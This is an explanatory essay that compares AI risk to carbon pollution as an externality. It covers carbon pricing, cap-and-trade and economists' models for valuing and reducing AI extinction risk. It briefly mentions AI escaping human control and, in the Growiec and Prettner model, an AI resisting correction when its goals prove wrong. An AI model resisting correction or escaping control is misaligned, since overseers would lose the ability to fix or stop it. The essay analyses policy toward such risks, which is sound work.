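# AI risk as an externality: the comparison with climate change and where it fails

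## How economists price carbon pollution

Some economists, lawyers and writers on AI safety describe the danger from advanced artificial intelligence as a cost that developers impose on everyone else, as polluters do with carbon dioxide, and propose managing it with tools that economists developed for climate change. Those tools are based on the idea of an externality, which is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on outsiders and is not reflected in the price. The customers of a coal plant pay for its fuel, wages and equipment, but neither they nor the plant's owners pay for the warming that its carbon dioxide causes, most of which harms people in other countries and later decades. Economists call the harm that the firm does not bear its external cost.

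A firm that does not pay the full cost of its production produces too much. The textbook remedy is a tax equal to the external cost of one more unit of the activity. This is called a Pigouvian tax, after the Cambridge economist Arthur Cecil Pigou, who made the case for it in 1920.

### One factory, with and without a tax

Suppose a factory makes paint and sells it at cost, because a higher price would attract competitors. Each extra tin requires $40 of materials, wages and equipment, which is the private marginal cost. The smoke from making each tin does $20 of damage to the neighbours' health, which is the external cost. At a price of P dollars, buyers want 100 − P tins a day.

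Without a tax, the price is $40 a tin and the factory sells 60 tins. Each tin costs society $60 when the harm from the smoke is included, but the buyers of the last 20 tins value them at only $40 to $60. A tax of $20 a tin raises the price to $60 and reduces sales to 40 tins. The table shows the net gain to everyone, which is the value of the paint to buyers above the price they pay, plus the tax revenue, minus the harm to the neighbours.

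| Policy | Price | Tins a day | Harm | Tax revenue | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $40 | 60 | $1,200 | $0 | $600 |
| $20 tax on each tin | $60 | 40 | $800 | $800 | $800 |
| $20 tax on each tin's smoke, where a $12 filter removes it | $52 | 48 | $0 | $0 | $1,152 |

The tax on tins leaves $800 of harm, but the policy has still worked, because the buyers of the remaining 40 tins value them at more than their full cost. The last row shows why economists prefer to tax the pollution rather than the product. If the factory can fit a filter for $12 a tin, a tax on smoke makes the filter worth buying, but a tax on tins gives the factory no reason to install it. Fitting the filter is an example of abatement, which means reducing a harmful emission at some cost.

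The government needed only one number to set the tax, the $20 of harm per tin. It did not have to know what a filter costs or how much buyers like paint. The harm per tin is constant in this example. When it rises with total output, the tax should equal the marginal damage, the extra harm from one more unit, at the level of output that results from the tax.

### From a tonne to a dollar figure

For carbon dioxide, the equivalent of the $20 is the social cost of carbon, the estimated money value of all present and future harm from emitting one more tonne. Economists calculate it with an integrated assessment model, which links the economy, emissions, climate and damages. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, describe four steps. First, modellers use projections of population and income to estimate future emissions. Second,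 a climate model converts the emissions into temperatures and sea levels. Third, a formula called a damage function converts these physical changes into economic losses. Fourth, the modellers discount each future year's losses to a present value and add them up. They run the model twice, the second time with a small extra pulse of emissions, and divide the difference in total damage by the tonnes in the pulse to get the social cost of carbon.

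The most widely used model of this kind is DICE, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus first built around 1990. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) presents the latest version, in which capital and labour produce the world's output, output produces emissions, and the resulting warming destroys a share of later output. Society can give up some consumption now to cut emissions, and the model finds the path of cuts that maximises the discounted sum of human welfare. As in the paint example, the optimal path still includes some pollution, and the world warms by 2.6 °C by 2100, compared with 3.6 °C under current policies.

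The damage function in DICE is quadratic. If T is the warming in degrees since 1765, the share of output lost is very close to

0.34% × T²

which gives 3.1% at 3 °C and 7.0% at 4.5 °C. Because the curve steepens, an extra tenth of a degree costs about three times as much at 3 °C as at 1 °C. The 3.1% is itself a sum. Barrage and Nordhaus took 1.6 points from a survey of published studies and one point from research on tipping points in the climate system, and they added half a point on their own judgement for harms that the studies miss. They calibrated the curve on warming of up to 4 °C and warn against using it beyond that. Other economists dispute its height: one alternative that Barrage and Nordhaus tested puts the loss at 3 °C at 9%.

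The discount rate affects the final figure more than any other choice. A loss of $100 a century from now counts as $37 today at a rate of 1% a year, $14 at 2%, and 76 cents at 5%. The rate partly reflects an expectation that later generations will be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them, and partly a preference for the present over the future. The next table compares the DICE estimates for a tonne emitted in 2020 with the average estimates that Rennert and colleagues obtained from GIVE, a newer model with separate damage functions for farming, energy use, sea-level rise, and deaths from heat and cold.

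| Discount rate | DICE, per tonne | GIVE, per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $32 | |
| 3% | $87 | $80 |
| 2% | $176 | $185 |
| 1.5% | | $308 |
| 1% | $485 | |

The two models give nearly the same estimate at the same discount rate, although different teams built them with different damage functions. Barrage and Nordhaus prefer a rate that starts at 4.5% and declines, which gives $66 under current policies and $50 on the optimal path. Rennert and colleagues prefer a near-term rate of 2%, which gives their headline figure of $185. They traced the increase to that figure from the $44 of an older version of DICE, and the last step, lowering the rate from 3% to 2%, accounted for about three quarters of it. The uncertainty is wide even at a fixed rate, with a 5%–95% range around the $185 of $44 to $413.

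### The official figure in the United States

American agencies have used such estimates in their cost-benefit analyses since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), and the figure has changed with the presidency. Under Barack Obama it was about $42 a tonne. The first Trump administration cut it to less than $5, mostly by counting only harm inside the United States and discounting future harm more steeply. The Biden administration counted global harm again and set the figure at $51, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later adopted $190.

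The United States has had no official figure since 2025. In January of that year President Trump disbanded the working group that maintained the estimates. In May Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies that the occasions for putting a money value on emissions would be "few to none" (*Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, 2025). His stated reason was that too much is uncertain, including the discount rate, future economic growth and whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. The scientific evidence that they are is not seriously in doubt. The uncertainty about discounting is real, as the table above shows, but leaving the harm out of a cost-benefit analysis has the same effect as valuing it at zero, which is far below the range that Rennert and colleagues found.

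The practice in 2026 follows Clark's guidance. In February the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with the vehicle emission standards that rested on it, and its analysis assigned no cost to the additional emissions. The agency estimated that Americans would gain up to $1 trillion over 25 years. In August the research institute Resources for the Future recalculated the effect for cars and other light vehicles in *Losing the Endangerment Finding* and found a loss of at least $700 billion. The price of carbon explains only part of that gap. The EPA had also counted only the first two and a half years of fuel savings. The institute dropped that assumption and used a model of the vehicle market to estimate directly how the repeal would change consumers' welfare.

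### Taxes and permits

A government can charge its chosen price directly through a carbon tax, which is easiest to collect where fuel enters the economy, at the mine, refinery or port. The charge then passes into the price of electricity, steel and flights. Firms that can avoid emitting a tonne for less than the tax have reason to do so, and the rest pay it. The cheapest reductions therefore happen first, and officials don't need to know where they are. Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991, but most of the world charges little or nothing. Barrage and Nordhaus put the average carbon price across all emissions at about $6 a tonne, roughly a tenth of their estimate of the harm each tonne does.

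Under cap-and-trade, the government limits total emissions instead of setting a price. It divides the limit into permits of one tonne each and lets firms buy and sell them. If permits trade at €75, a plant that can cut a tonne for €20 will cut it and sell the spare permit, while a plant whose next reduction would cost €90 will buy a permit. A €75 tax would lead to the same cuts, but a tax leaves total emissions uncertain, while a cap leaves the price uncertain.

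The European Union has run the best-known system of this kind since 2005. It requires power plants and heavy industry to hold a permit for every tonne they emit, and covers about 40% of the bloc's emissions. National governments gave away almost all the first permits, based on generous forecasts of emissions. When the first audited figures came out in April 2006, emissions were lower than the number of permits. The price halved within days from about €30, and was close to zero by the end of 2007. It crashed again after the 2008 recession, because factories produced less while the supply of permits stayed as planned. By 2013 firms held around two billion spare permits, more than a year's worth of emissions, and the price was near €5.

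The price recovered because rules made permits scarcer. The EU delayed the sale of 900 million permits, and in 2019 it opened a market stability reserve that withdraws permits when the surplus is large. A 2023 revision sped up the cap's annual decline to 4.3%, rising to 4.4% from 2028 (Xinhua, *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden*, 2026). The price briefly passed €100 in early 2023. In July 2026 officials valued 400 million permits at about €30 billion (Abnett, *Factbox-The EU’s plan to overhaul its carbon market*, 2026), which implies roughly €75 ($86) each. That is close to the estimates of harm at a 3% discount rate and less than half of those at 2%. The price depends on the scarcity of permits and was not set to match either set of estimates.

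Emissions from the covered plants were about 1,033 million tonnes in 2024, almost 50% below their 2005 level, according to Agence Europe's *ETS* (2025), and the European Commission reports a further fall of 1.3% across the system in 2025. The carbon price did not cause all of this decline. It was below €10 for most of the years from 2012 to 2017, when emissions were already falling. Subsidies for wind and solar power also reduced emissions, as did weak demand. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, attributes most of the 5.5% drop in German industrial emissions in 2025 to the poor state of the economy.

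The tightening may not last either. In July 2026 the Commission proposed slowing the cap's decline to 3.7% a year from 2031 and 1.7% from 2036, and extending free permits for heavy industry to 2038. It says the system would still meet the EU's climate goal for 2040. By November a leaked compromise included concessions meant to shield industry from rising carbon costs, and environmental groups warned that these could undermine that goal, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026).

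### Why a tonne of carbon dioxide is easy to price

Economists disagree about how high a carbon price should be, but rarely about whether to set it per tonne of carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide has five properties that make a price per tonne workable, and few other pollutants have all five.

Carbon pollution is measurable. Burning a tonne of carbon yields about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so an inspector can calculate a power plant's emissions from its fuel receipts without putting an instrument in the chimney.

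A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in Poland does the same harm as a tonne emitted in Texas, because the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere within a year or two. Firms can therefore trade permits across a continent. This would not work for soot, because moving emissions from an empty plain to a city would harm more people.

The warming from many sources is, for practical purposes, the sum of what each contributes. The world emits around 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and even a large plant changes that total so little that the next tonne does the same damage whoever emits it, so one price can apply to all emitters. In 2026 the EPA left climate costs out of its vehicle analysis, arguing that the effect on temperature was so slight that the uncertainty would far exceed it. Resources for the Future replied that slight changes from many policies add up to large ones.

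Carbon dioxide also stays in the atmosphere for a long time. About 30% of a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon is still in the air a century later. Whether a firm emits a tonne this year or next therefore matters little for the eventual warming, so the EU can let firms save permits for later use. This persistence spreads the harm over centuries, which makes the estimates depend heavily on the discount rate.

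The last property is a nearly constant ratio of warming to total emissions. As carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, each further tonne traps a little less heat than the one before, but the oceans and land also absorb a smaller share of it, and the two effects roughly cancel. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, put the ratio at about 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. That range is wide, but the relationship is close to linear throughout it, so a government can estimate warming from the number of tonnes emitted, although scientists are still narrowing down the exact ratio.

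## The argument that AI risk is an externality like carbon

The comparison between AI and climate change is more than twenty years old, but for most of that time AI was the less prominent of the two. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk is a global public good, which markets may undersupply. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom's passage reappears in *x risks are a tragedies of the commons*, a later post on the forum LessWrong.

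Two years later Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and pioneer of the economic analysis of law, discussed climate change alongside other disasters in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. A hostile review in Mises Daily, a libertarian outlet, reported that he wanted a heavy tax on emissions and quoted his worry that superintelligent robots might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us". According to Parson's review of the book, *The Big One* (2007), Posner did not analyse the robots further because he thought they would need decades of scientific advance. He concentrated on asteroids, climate change, bioterrorism and a physics experiment that might, in theory, turn the Earth into a small, dense ball of "strange" matter.

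Posner believed that cost-benefit analysis could handle all four. Parson agreed that each deserved more attention but thought that applying the same method to all of them failed, most clearly for the particle collider. The collider resembles AI more than climate change does, because the danger came from a research programme and the only evident way to reduce it was to do less research. Posner put the collider's net benefit at $400 million and the expected cost of destroying the Earth at $500 million, so the project was not worth doing. Parson pointed out that another published limit on the probability would cut the expected cost to $10 million, which would make the project worthwhile.

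The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that unlikely catastrophes can dominate a cost-benefit analysis, and he listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen or so nightmare scenarios. He thought climate change far more critical than the others, though he allowed that this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition". He explained why he ranked two of them lower. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids strike, and natural selection has already tested countless combinations of genes, which makes a disaster from modified crops less plausible. He gave no reason for computers, and neither of these would apply to AI, which has no long record of past cases and no known natural limit on the damage. The same gaps worried him about the climate.

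Economists on the other side of that debate also mentioned AI, usually in passing. William Nordhaus, replying to Weitzman in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), listed "robotic enslavement" with asteroids as an exotic possibility. A 2016 post on the economics site Econlib reproduced a longer list of Nordhaus's, which included alien invaders, to help argue against Weitzman's conclusions.

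### Newman's parallels and differences

The fullest comparison came in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, when the software entrepreneur Steve Newman published *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* on his blog, Second Thoughts. He was less interested in pricing than in how a political movement makes progress against an overwhelming problem, but most later versions of the analogy use points he listed.

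Newman saw a common cause behind many of the harms in each case. Greenhouse gases cause heatwaves, droughts and rising seas, and growing AI capability leads to disinformation, lost jobs and possibly a loss of human control. Both causes have many sources. The gases come from transport, cement and rice farming, and AI capability grows through bigger budgets, better training methods and specialised chips. The first remedies people thought of, using far less energy or halting AI development, were very costly, but new technology may make cheaper ones possible. Because many parties contribute, governments must act, eventually through international agreements, and they need skilled regulators to do it.

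Newman also expected AI policy to develop as climate policy had. Legislators found carbon pricing hard to enact and filled it with loopholes, and most progress came from a patchwork of efficiency standards, subsidies and research grants. Firms often ignored even changes that would have saved them money, such as better insulation, so governments had to add mandates. Neither problem has an obvious safe level to aim for. Each tenth of a degree of warming does somewhat more damage, and the 2 °C target is a rallying point with no special physical meaning. Newman thought the same was true of most AI harms. The one big exception was the point at which AI could escape human control, and nobody knows where that point is.

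The table gives the differences he found.

| | Climate change | AI | Harder problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Warming is measurable | Capability is hard to measure, and risk harder | AI |
| Signs of progress | Wind farms and new jobs | Mostly disasters that do not happen | AI |
| Safer technology | Often cheaper than the polluting kind | Unlikely to be cheaper than the unsafe kind | AI |
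| Speed | Slow | Probably faster, with possible sudden leaps | AI |
| Worst case | Very bad, but not extinction | Extinction | AI |
| Cost of action | Many trillions of dollars | Trivial in comparison | Climate |
| Effect of red tape | Mostly blocks clean projects | Slows risky ones | Climate |
| Industry's attitude | Long refused to admit the problem | Many practitioners admit it | Climate |

The entry on cost is the most doubtful because it covers only money spent on safety measures. A slowdown would also delay any benefits of the technology, as Newman himself noted in discussing red tape. The idea of a single channel also fits AI less well. Unlike two tonnes of carbon dioxide, two equally capable models can pose very different risks, depending on how well their developers can control them.

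Newman advised patience because he expected the most serious risks in the middle and long run. By 2026 some people expected them sooner. An energy researcher writing in Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future, described AI as "like climate change on steroids". The researcher argued that both dangers are global, possibly irreversible and possibly existential, but that the worst of climate change is decades or centuries away, while some AI experts fear a catastrophe within several years.

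### The argument step by step

In May 2026 Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, put the case in the language of economic theory in his Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). The argument that he and others make has five steps:

1. Developing frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far, raises the chance of a catastrophe.
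2. Most of the loss would fall on people outside the companies that develop them.
3. Markets do not charge the companies for imposing that risk.
4. The companies therefore develop too much, or spend too little on safety.
5. Governments should correct this with a tax, liability or some other policy.

Leigh based the claim that development raises the risk partly on a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their median probability of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. These figures are opinions about AI as a whole. The survey did not cover the marginal damage, which is needed to set a Pigouvian tax and here means the extra risk from one more model or from developing AI a month faster.

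The claim about markets is easier to defend. Customers will punish a company whose model deletes their files, so companies have a commercial reason to fix faults that show up in ordinary use. They have much less reason to fix one that would show up only once, in a disaster. Insurance does not supply that reason. Leigh compares the risk with house fires, which strike about one home in 300 each year, so insurers have enough experience to work out a premium. They have no such record for human extinction, and no insurer would be left to pay a claim.

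"Too much development" and "too little safety" are separate complaints that call for different remedies. In the paint example, a tax on tins reduced production, while a tax on smoke led the factory to fit a filter. Leigh's complaint is mainly that there is too little safety. He wrote that the economic problem is "the composition of innovation" rather than innovation as such.

His model makes this precise. Let M be the effort that society puts into reducing the risk, which he calls mitigation. His basic claim is that

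marginal social benefit of M > marginal private benefit of M

so people acting for themselves will do too little of it. The probability of extinction, p, depends on two stocks. One is dangerous capability, A, which for AI includes more powerful and autonomous models, better hacking and faster AI-assisted research. The other is defensive capacity, D, which includes research on controlling models, tests, monitoring, and institutions willing to delay a release. Risk rises with A and falls with D:

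p = p(A, D), with ∂p/∂A > 0 and ∂p/∂D < 0

Mitigation can work through either stock, so its total effect is

dp/dM = (∂p/∂A)(∂A/∂M) + (∂p/∂D)(∂D/∂M)

A raises risk and mitigation restrains it, so the first product is negative. D reduces risk and mitigation strengthens it, so the second is negative too. Risk grows when A grows faster than D. Companies have strong reasons to add to A, because capability brings profit, and weaker reasons to add to D, because much of the benefit goes to rivals and later generations.

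The model gives the direction of each effect but not its size, and it has no units for either stock. The two stocks are also hard to separate. Leigh observed that faster DNA synthesis helps both vaccine researchers and would-be attackers, and an AI model that is good at breaking into computers is also good at finding the vulnerabilities that need fixing. A policy that limits A may also limit some of D.

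The last step, from market failure to government action, also requires that the harm companies do not pay for outweigh any benefits to outsiders that they are not paid for, and that the policy's benefits exceed its costs.

### Developers would die too

Some writers on AI safety reject the claim that most of the loss falls on outsiders. A coal company's owners can live comfortably while others suffer from the warming, but AI developers could not escape human extinction. Rational, well-informed developers therefore already have a strong reason to be careful.

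This is true, but an externality depends on the share of the harm that falls on other people. Suppose that 10,000 people make a company's decisions or own most of it. If all 8 billion people in the world died, those 10,000 would account for one in 800,000 of the deaths. Even if the company had 10 million shareholders, they would account for only one in 800.

Suppose that releasing a model now, instead of testing it for six more months, would add one in 10,000 to the probability of extinction and earn this company's 10,000 insiders an extra $1 billion, or $100,000 each. Economists value such risks using the value of a statistical life, which is the money value of small reductions in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If that value is $10 million, an insider should be willing to pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying. Purely selfish insiders would therefore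 release the model, because each would be $99,000 better off. The release would cause 800,000 expected deaths, including one among the insiders.

A coal plant's owners bear the same tiny share of the harm. If a plant emits 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, the damage at $185 a tonne is $925 million. If that damage is spread evenly over the world's population, 10,000 owners bear about $1,200 of it, or 12 cents each, which is too little to make any of them change course. An AI developer's share is just as small, but it includes his own life, so at some level of risk self-interest will stop him. In the example that level is 1%, where the danger to each insider is worth the full $100,000. A 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, so the limit set by self-interest is far looser than the one the rest of the world would choose.

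The objection also applies only to disasters that developers could not escape. A pandemic engineered with the help of AI might kill a tenth of humanity but spare most of the people who built the model. Leigh also worried that a company or government might use superintelligent AI to gain overwhelming power. Its leaders would benefit, and nearly all of the harm would fall on other people.

Counting the lives that extinction would prevent reduces the insiders' share of the harm further. Philosophers disagree about whether to count them. Those lives are part of the harm on what Derek Parfit called the total view, but on a strict person-affecting view nobody is wronged by never being born. The calculation above includes only people now alive, so the externality exists on either view.

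The objection does show that selfishness may not be the main reason companies take large risks. Disagreement about the probability of extinction may explain more of what they do. A selfish engineer who put it at 10% would turn down $100,000 to continue, unless he thought rivals would build the same thing anyway. An entirely unselfish engineer might go ahead if he put it at one in a billion, because the model could save more lives than the eight people it would be expected to kill. Estimates do differ this much. A collection by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, which Leigh cites, ranges from zero to well above 10%.

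If so, research and testing could do more good than a tax. A tax makes a company act as though it cared about strangers, but officials can set it correctly only if they know the risk better than the company does. The two explanations are also connected. Better knowledge of the danger mostly benefits outsiders, so a company has too little reason to pay for it. And when several companies make honest but imperfect estimates, the one that underestimates the risk most will tend to move first and expose everyone else to its mistake.

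### Why the two sides cannot bargain

Externalities do not always need a government remedy. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that people can settle them by negotiation if legal rights are clear and bargaining costs little. If the paint factory has a right to pollute, the neighbours can offer it $15 a tin to fit the $12 filter. Both sides gain, because the filter spares the neighbours $20 of harm. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the factory will buy the filter. The air ends up clean in both cases, and the legal rights affect only who pays.

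With AI there are 8 billion neighbours, and each would do best to let the others pay, which economists call free-riding. Future people, as Leigh noted, cannot bargain, sue or buy insurance. The legal rights are also unclear. No court has settled whether a company may expose the whole world to a small chance of extinction, or what it would owe for doing so. Even a clear right would be worth little if the event that violated it also destroyed the courts that could enforce it.

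Paying developers to stop would also give others a reason to start and demand the same payment. Disagreement about the odds of extinction does not help either, though such disagreement makes trade easier in many markets. A company that thinks extinction is almost impossible should be willing to sell cheap insurance against it, but people who fear extinction would not buy the policy because nobody would be alive to collect.

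Bargaining fails for carbon too, mostly because there are so many parties and many of them are not yet born. But climate damage is usually gradual and leaves survivors, so a polluter could in principle compensate victims afterwards. Governments can also negotiate for their citizens, which reduces the number of parties from billions to about 200.

### Public goods and races

People who call AI risk an externality often add that safety is a public good and that developers are in a race. Leigh discussed all three, but they are different problems, and solving one could leave the others unsolved.

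A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be shut out of. A lower risk of extinction fits this description, as Bostrom argued. In this sense the public-good claim adds little, since reducing any harm that falls on everyone benefits everyone. A commenter on *x risks are a tragedies of the commons* doubted that the related idea of a commons fit well. Communities usually protect a shared resource such as a pasture by putting someone in charge of limiting its use, and it is hard to see who could take charge of humanity's survival.

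Safety knowledge is a public good in a second and more useful sense. If one company publishes a reliable way to detect deception in models, its rivals can use it without paying. Companies would therefore invest too little in such research even if they had to pay for every harm they caused. The usual remedy is public funding. Climate policy has the same two parts. A carbon tax gives firms a reason to buy solar panels, and research grants help inventors improve them. Newman noted that panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they did in 2023.

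The externality is a separate problem from the race between developers. A company with no rivals would have no reason to hurry, yet it could still accept risks on behalf of 8 billion other people. Two developers who cared about everyone on Earth might still race if each distrusted the other's methods and expected the other to press on regardless. A tax on both would make haste more expensive for each, but a tax in only one country could give the lead to a developer elsewhere. The Resources article conflates the two problems when it blames the lack of federal rules for the companies' "breakneck race to superintelligence". Such rules could make American companies account for harm to outsiders, but they would not bind a Chinese competitor.

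### AI's own carbon emissions

AI also causes actual carbon pollution. A data centre that draws one gigawatt from gas-fired power stations all year causes about 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, which do roughly $650 million of harm at $185 a tonne. This is an ordinary climate externality that a carbon price would cover.

A data centre's carbon emissions are almost unrelated to the risk of catastrophe. If it switched to nuclear power, its emissions would fall close to zero, but the models it trained would be just as dangerous. The two issues still overlap in politics. Local opposition has halted or delayed about $156 billion of proposed data centres in the United States, according to a report cited in Resources. The article attributes this opposition mainly to people wanting a say in what companies build near them and a share of the benefits. A developer could satisfy these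 opponents by hiring locally and paying more property tax, without making its models any safer.

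## Attempts to put a money value on AI risk

A government can base a carbon tax on the social cost of carbon, which is the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists have also estimated the value of removing some or all of the total risk from AI, in some cases at trillions of dollars. But nobody has estimated the harm from one more training run, which is the kind of figure a tax on AI would need.

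### Jones's estimate

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones compared AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic. Covid-19 had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and the United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid the disease. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from AI over the next decade or two is at least as high as that mortality rate, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

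Jones did not rely much on this comparison. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to give up. An earlier model he built with two colleagues implied that people would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid all Covid deaths. Another difference is that people who stayed at home during the pandemic were largely protecting themselves, whereas nobody can buy private protection from extinction.

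His main argument uses the value of a statistical life, which American agencies put at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth 1% of that, or $100,000, to each person. This is more than GDP per person, which is $85,000, but it is a single payment to protect the rest of a life. Spread over 20 years, it comes to between 5% and 6% of GDP a year.

This is the most that people should pay to remove the whole risk. How much they should actually spend depends on how much safety the money buys. In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for one period, at the end of which humanity either dies out or survives. The best split satisfies

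s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income spent on safety, η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more, δ is the risk, and V is the value of the rest of a person's life in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth. With cautious values of 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

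In the full model, spending lowers the risk at a diminishing rate:

δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φe^(−αx)]

Here x is spending, δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. Jones's baseline assumes that people care only about their own lives and face a 1% risk that materialises after ten years. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. The table shows how this result changes when one assumption changes.

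| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
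| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations. He drew the initial risk from between 0% and 2%, the removable share from between 0% and 100%, and the value of a life from between $5 million and $15 million, treating every value in each range as equally likely. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of simulations where the best level was zero fell to 13%. These averages depend on the ranges he chose. The 8.1% figure also averages the best choices of governments that know which simulation matches the real world, so it is not necessarily the best choice for a government that doesn't know.

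The zeros come from simulations in which the risk is low or money does little to reduce it. Jones gives a rule of thumb: spend nothing if

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years of spending, and W is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so spending is worthwhile. With an initial risk of 0.1%, the result is 0.3 and the best spending is zero.

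The T in this rule is hard to justify. In the baseline, eliminating all the removable risk is worth 60% of a year's GDP. Spending a full year's GDP eliminates half of that risk, which is worth 30% of a year's GDP, so the spending costs more than it is worth. The 15.8% figure has the same problem. Over ten years, that spending comes to about $134,000 a person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to include the effect of ten years' spending but the cost of only one year's.

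If the cost of all ten years is included, the best level of spending at a 1% risk is zero, and the average across the simulations would be well below 8.1%. Each result for a given level of risk now applies to a risk ten times as high, so the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP for a 10% risk and 8.3% for a 5% risk. Those two risk levels are the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Leigh used, so Jones's case for very heavy spending still holds for anyone who accepts them. At a 1% risk, his case holds only if safety spending works better than he assumed.

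Jones's formula makes the first billion dollars spent on reducing AI risk hardly more effective than the hundredth billion, though funders would presumably start with the most promising research. In an early draft, Jones called spending at least 1% of GDP "optimal" in most scenarios, but he later changed this to "can be justified". For the United States, 1% is more than $310 billion a year. In an interview for Stanford's business school, he said that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026).

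### A cost-benefit test for governments

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley asked whether a particular set of measures would pass the cost-benefit test that American agencies apply to road safety. They wanted an argument that did not depend on counting future generations, because including so many people can make the expected loss enormous or even infinite. Voters would not accept the sacrifices that such a loss seems to justify, but they already accept cost-benefit analysis.

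They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war), they put the combined risk at about 1.85% per decade. That gives an average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

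Shulman and Thornley's measures would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume the measures would reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%. The benefits exceed the costs even on these cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which raises the ratio of benefits to costs above 5. If that reduction is valued at the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and discounted at 3%, the ratio is above 20.

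The weak point in Shulman and Thornley's argument is their estimate that the measures would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They support it by asking the reader to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. The estimate is a judgement, and the measures would fail the test if the true reduction were below about 0.06 percentage points.

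The calculation is also mostly about pandemics. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the measures' total of about $320 billion. At the same cautious values, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it reduced the risk of a catastrophe by one in 65,000. This threshold is much easier to meet than the one for Jones's 15.8%, because the sum is so much smaller.

### How much risk growth is worth

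Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, included the economic growth that AI might bring, a trade-off that Jones had modelled in 2024. They considered AI that can do all economically valuable work, and split the path to disaster into steps. The AI has to be built (probability p₁) and to take over the important decisions (p₂). Then either its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), or they begin well but the AI resists correction when they later prove wrong (p₄). The probability of doom is

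p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Growiec and Prettner calculated the risk of immediate extinction at which a planner acting for humanity would be indifferent between a future in which AI takes over and one in which it does not. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year if AI does not take over and, in the main case, by 30% a year if it takes over and has the right goals.

The risk a planner would accept depends almost entirely on how much extra wealth adds to welfare. In Growiec and Prettner's baseline, each doubling of consumption adds half as much welfare as the doubling before it, and the planner accepts a risk of about one in 100,000. If every doubling adds the same amount, the planner accepts a risk of 45%. Economists consider both assumptions reasonable enough to use, though Growiec and Prettner think the evidence favours the first.

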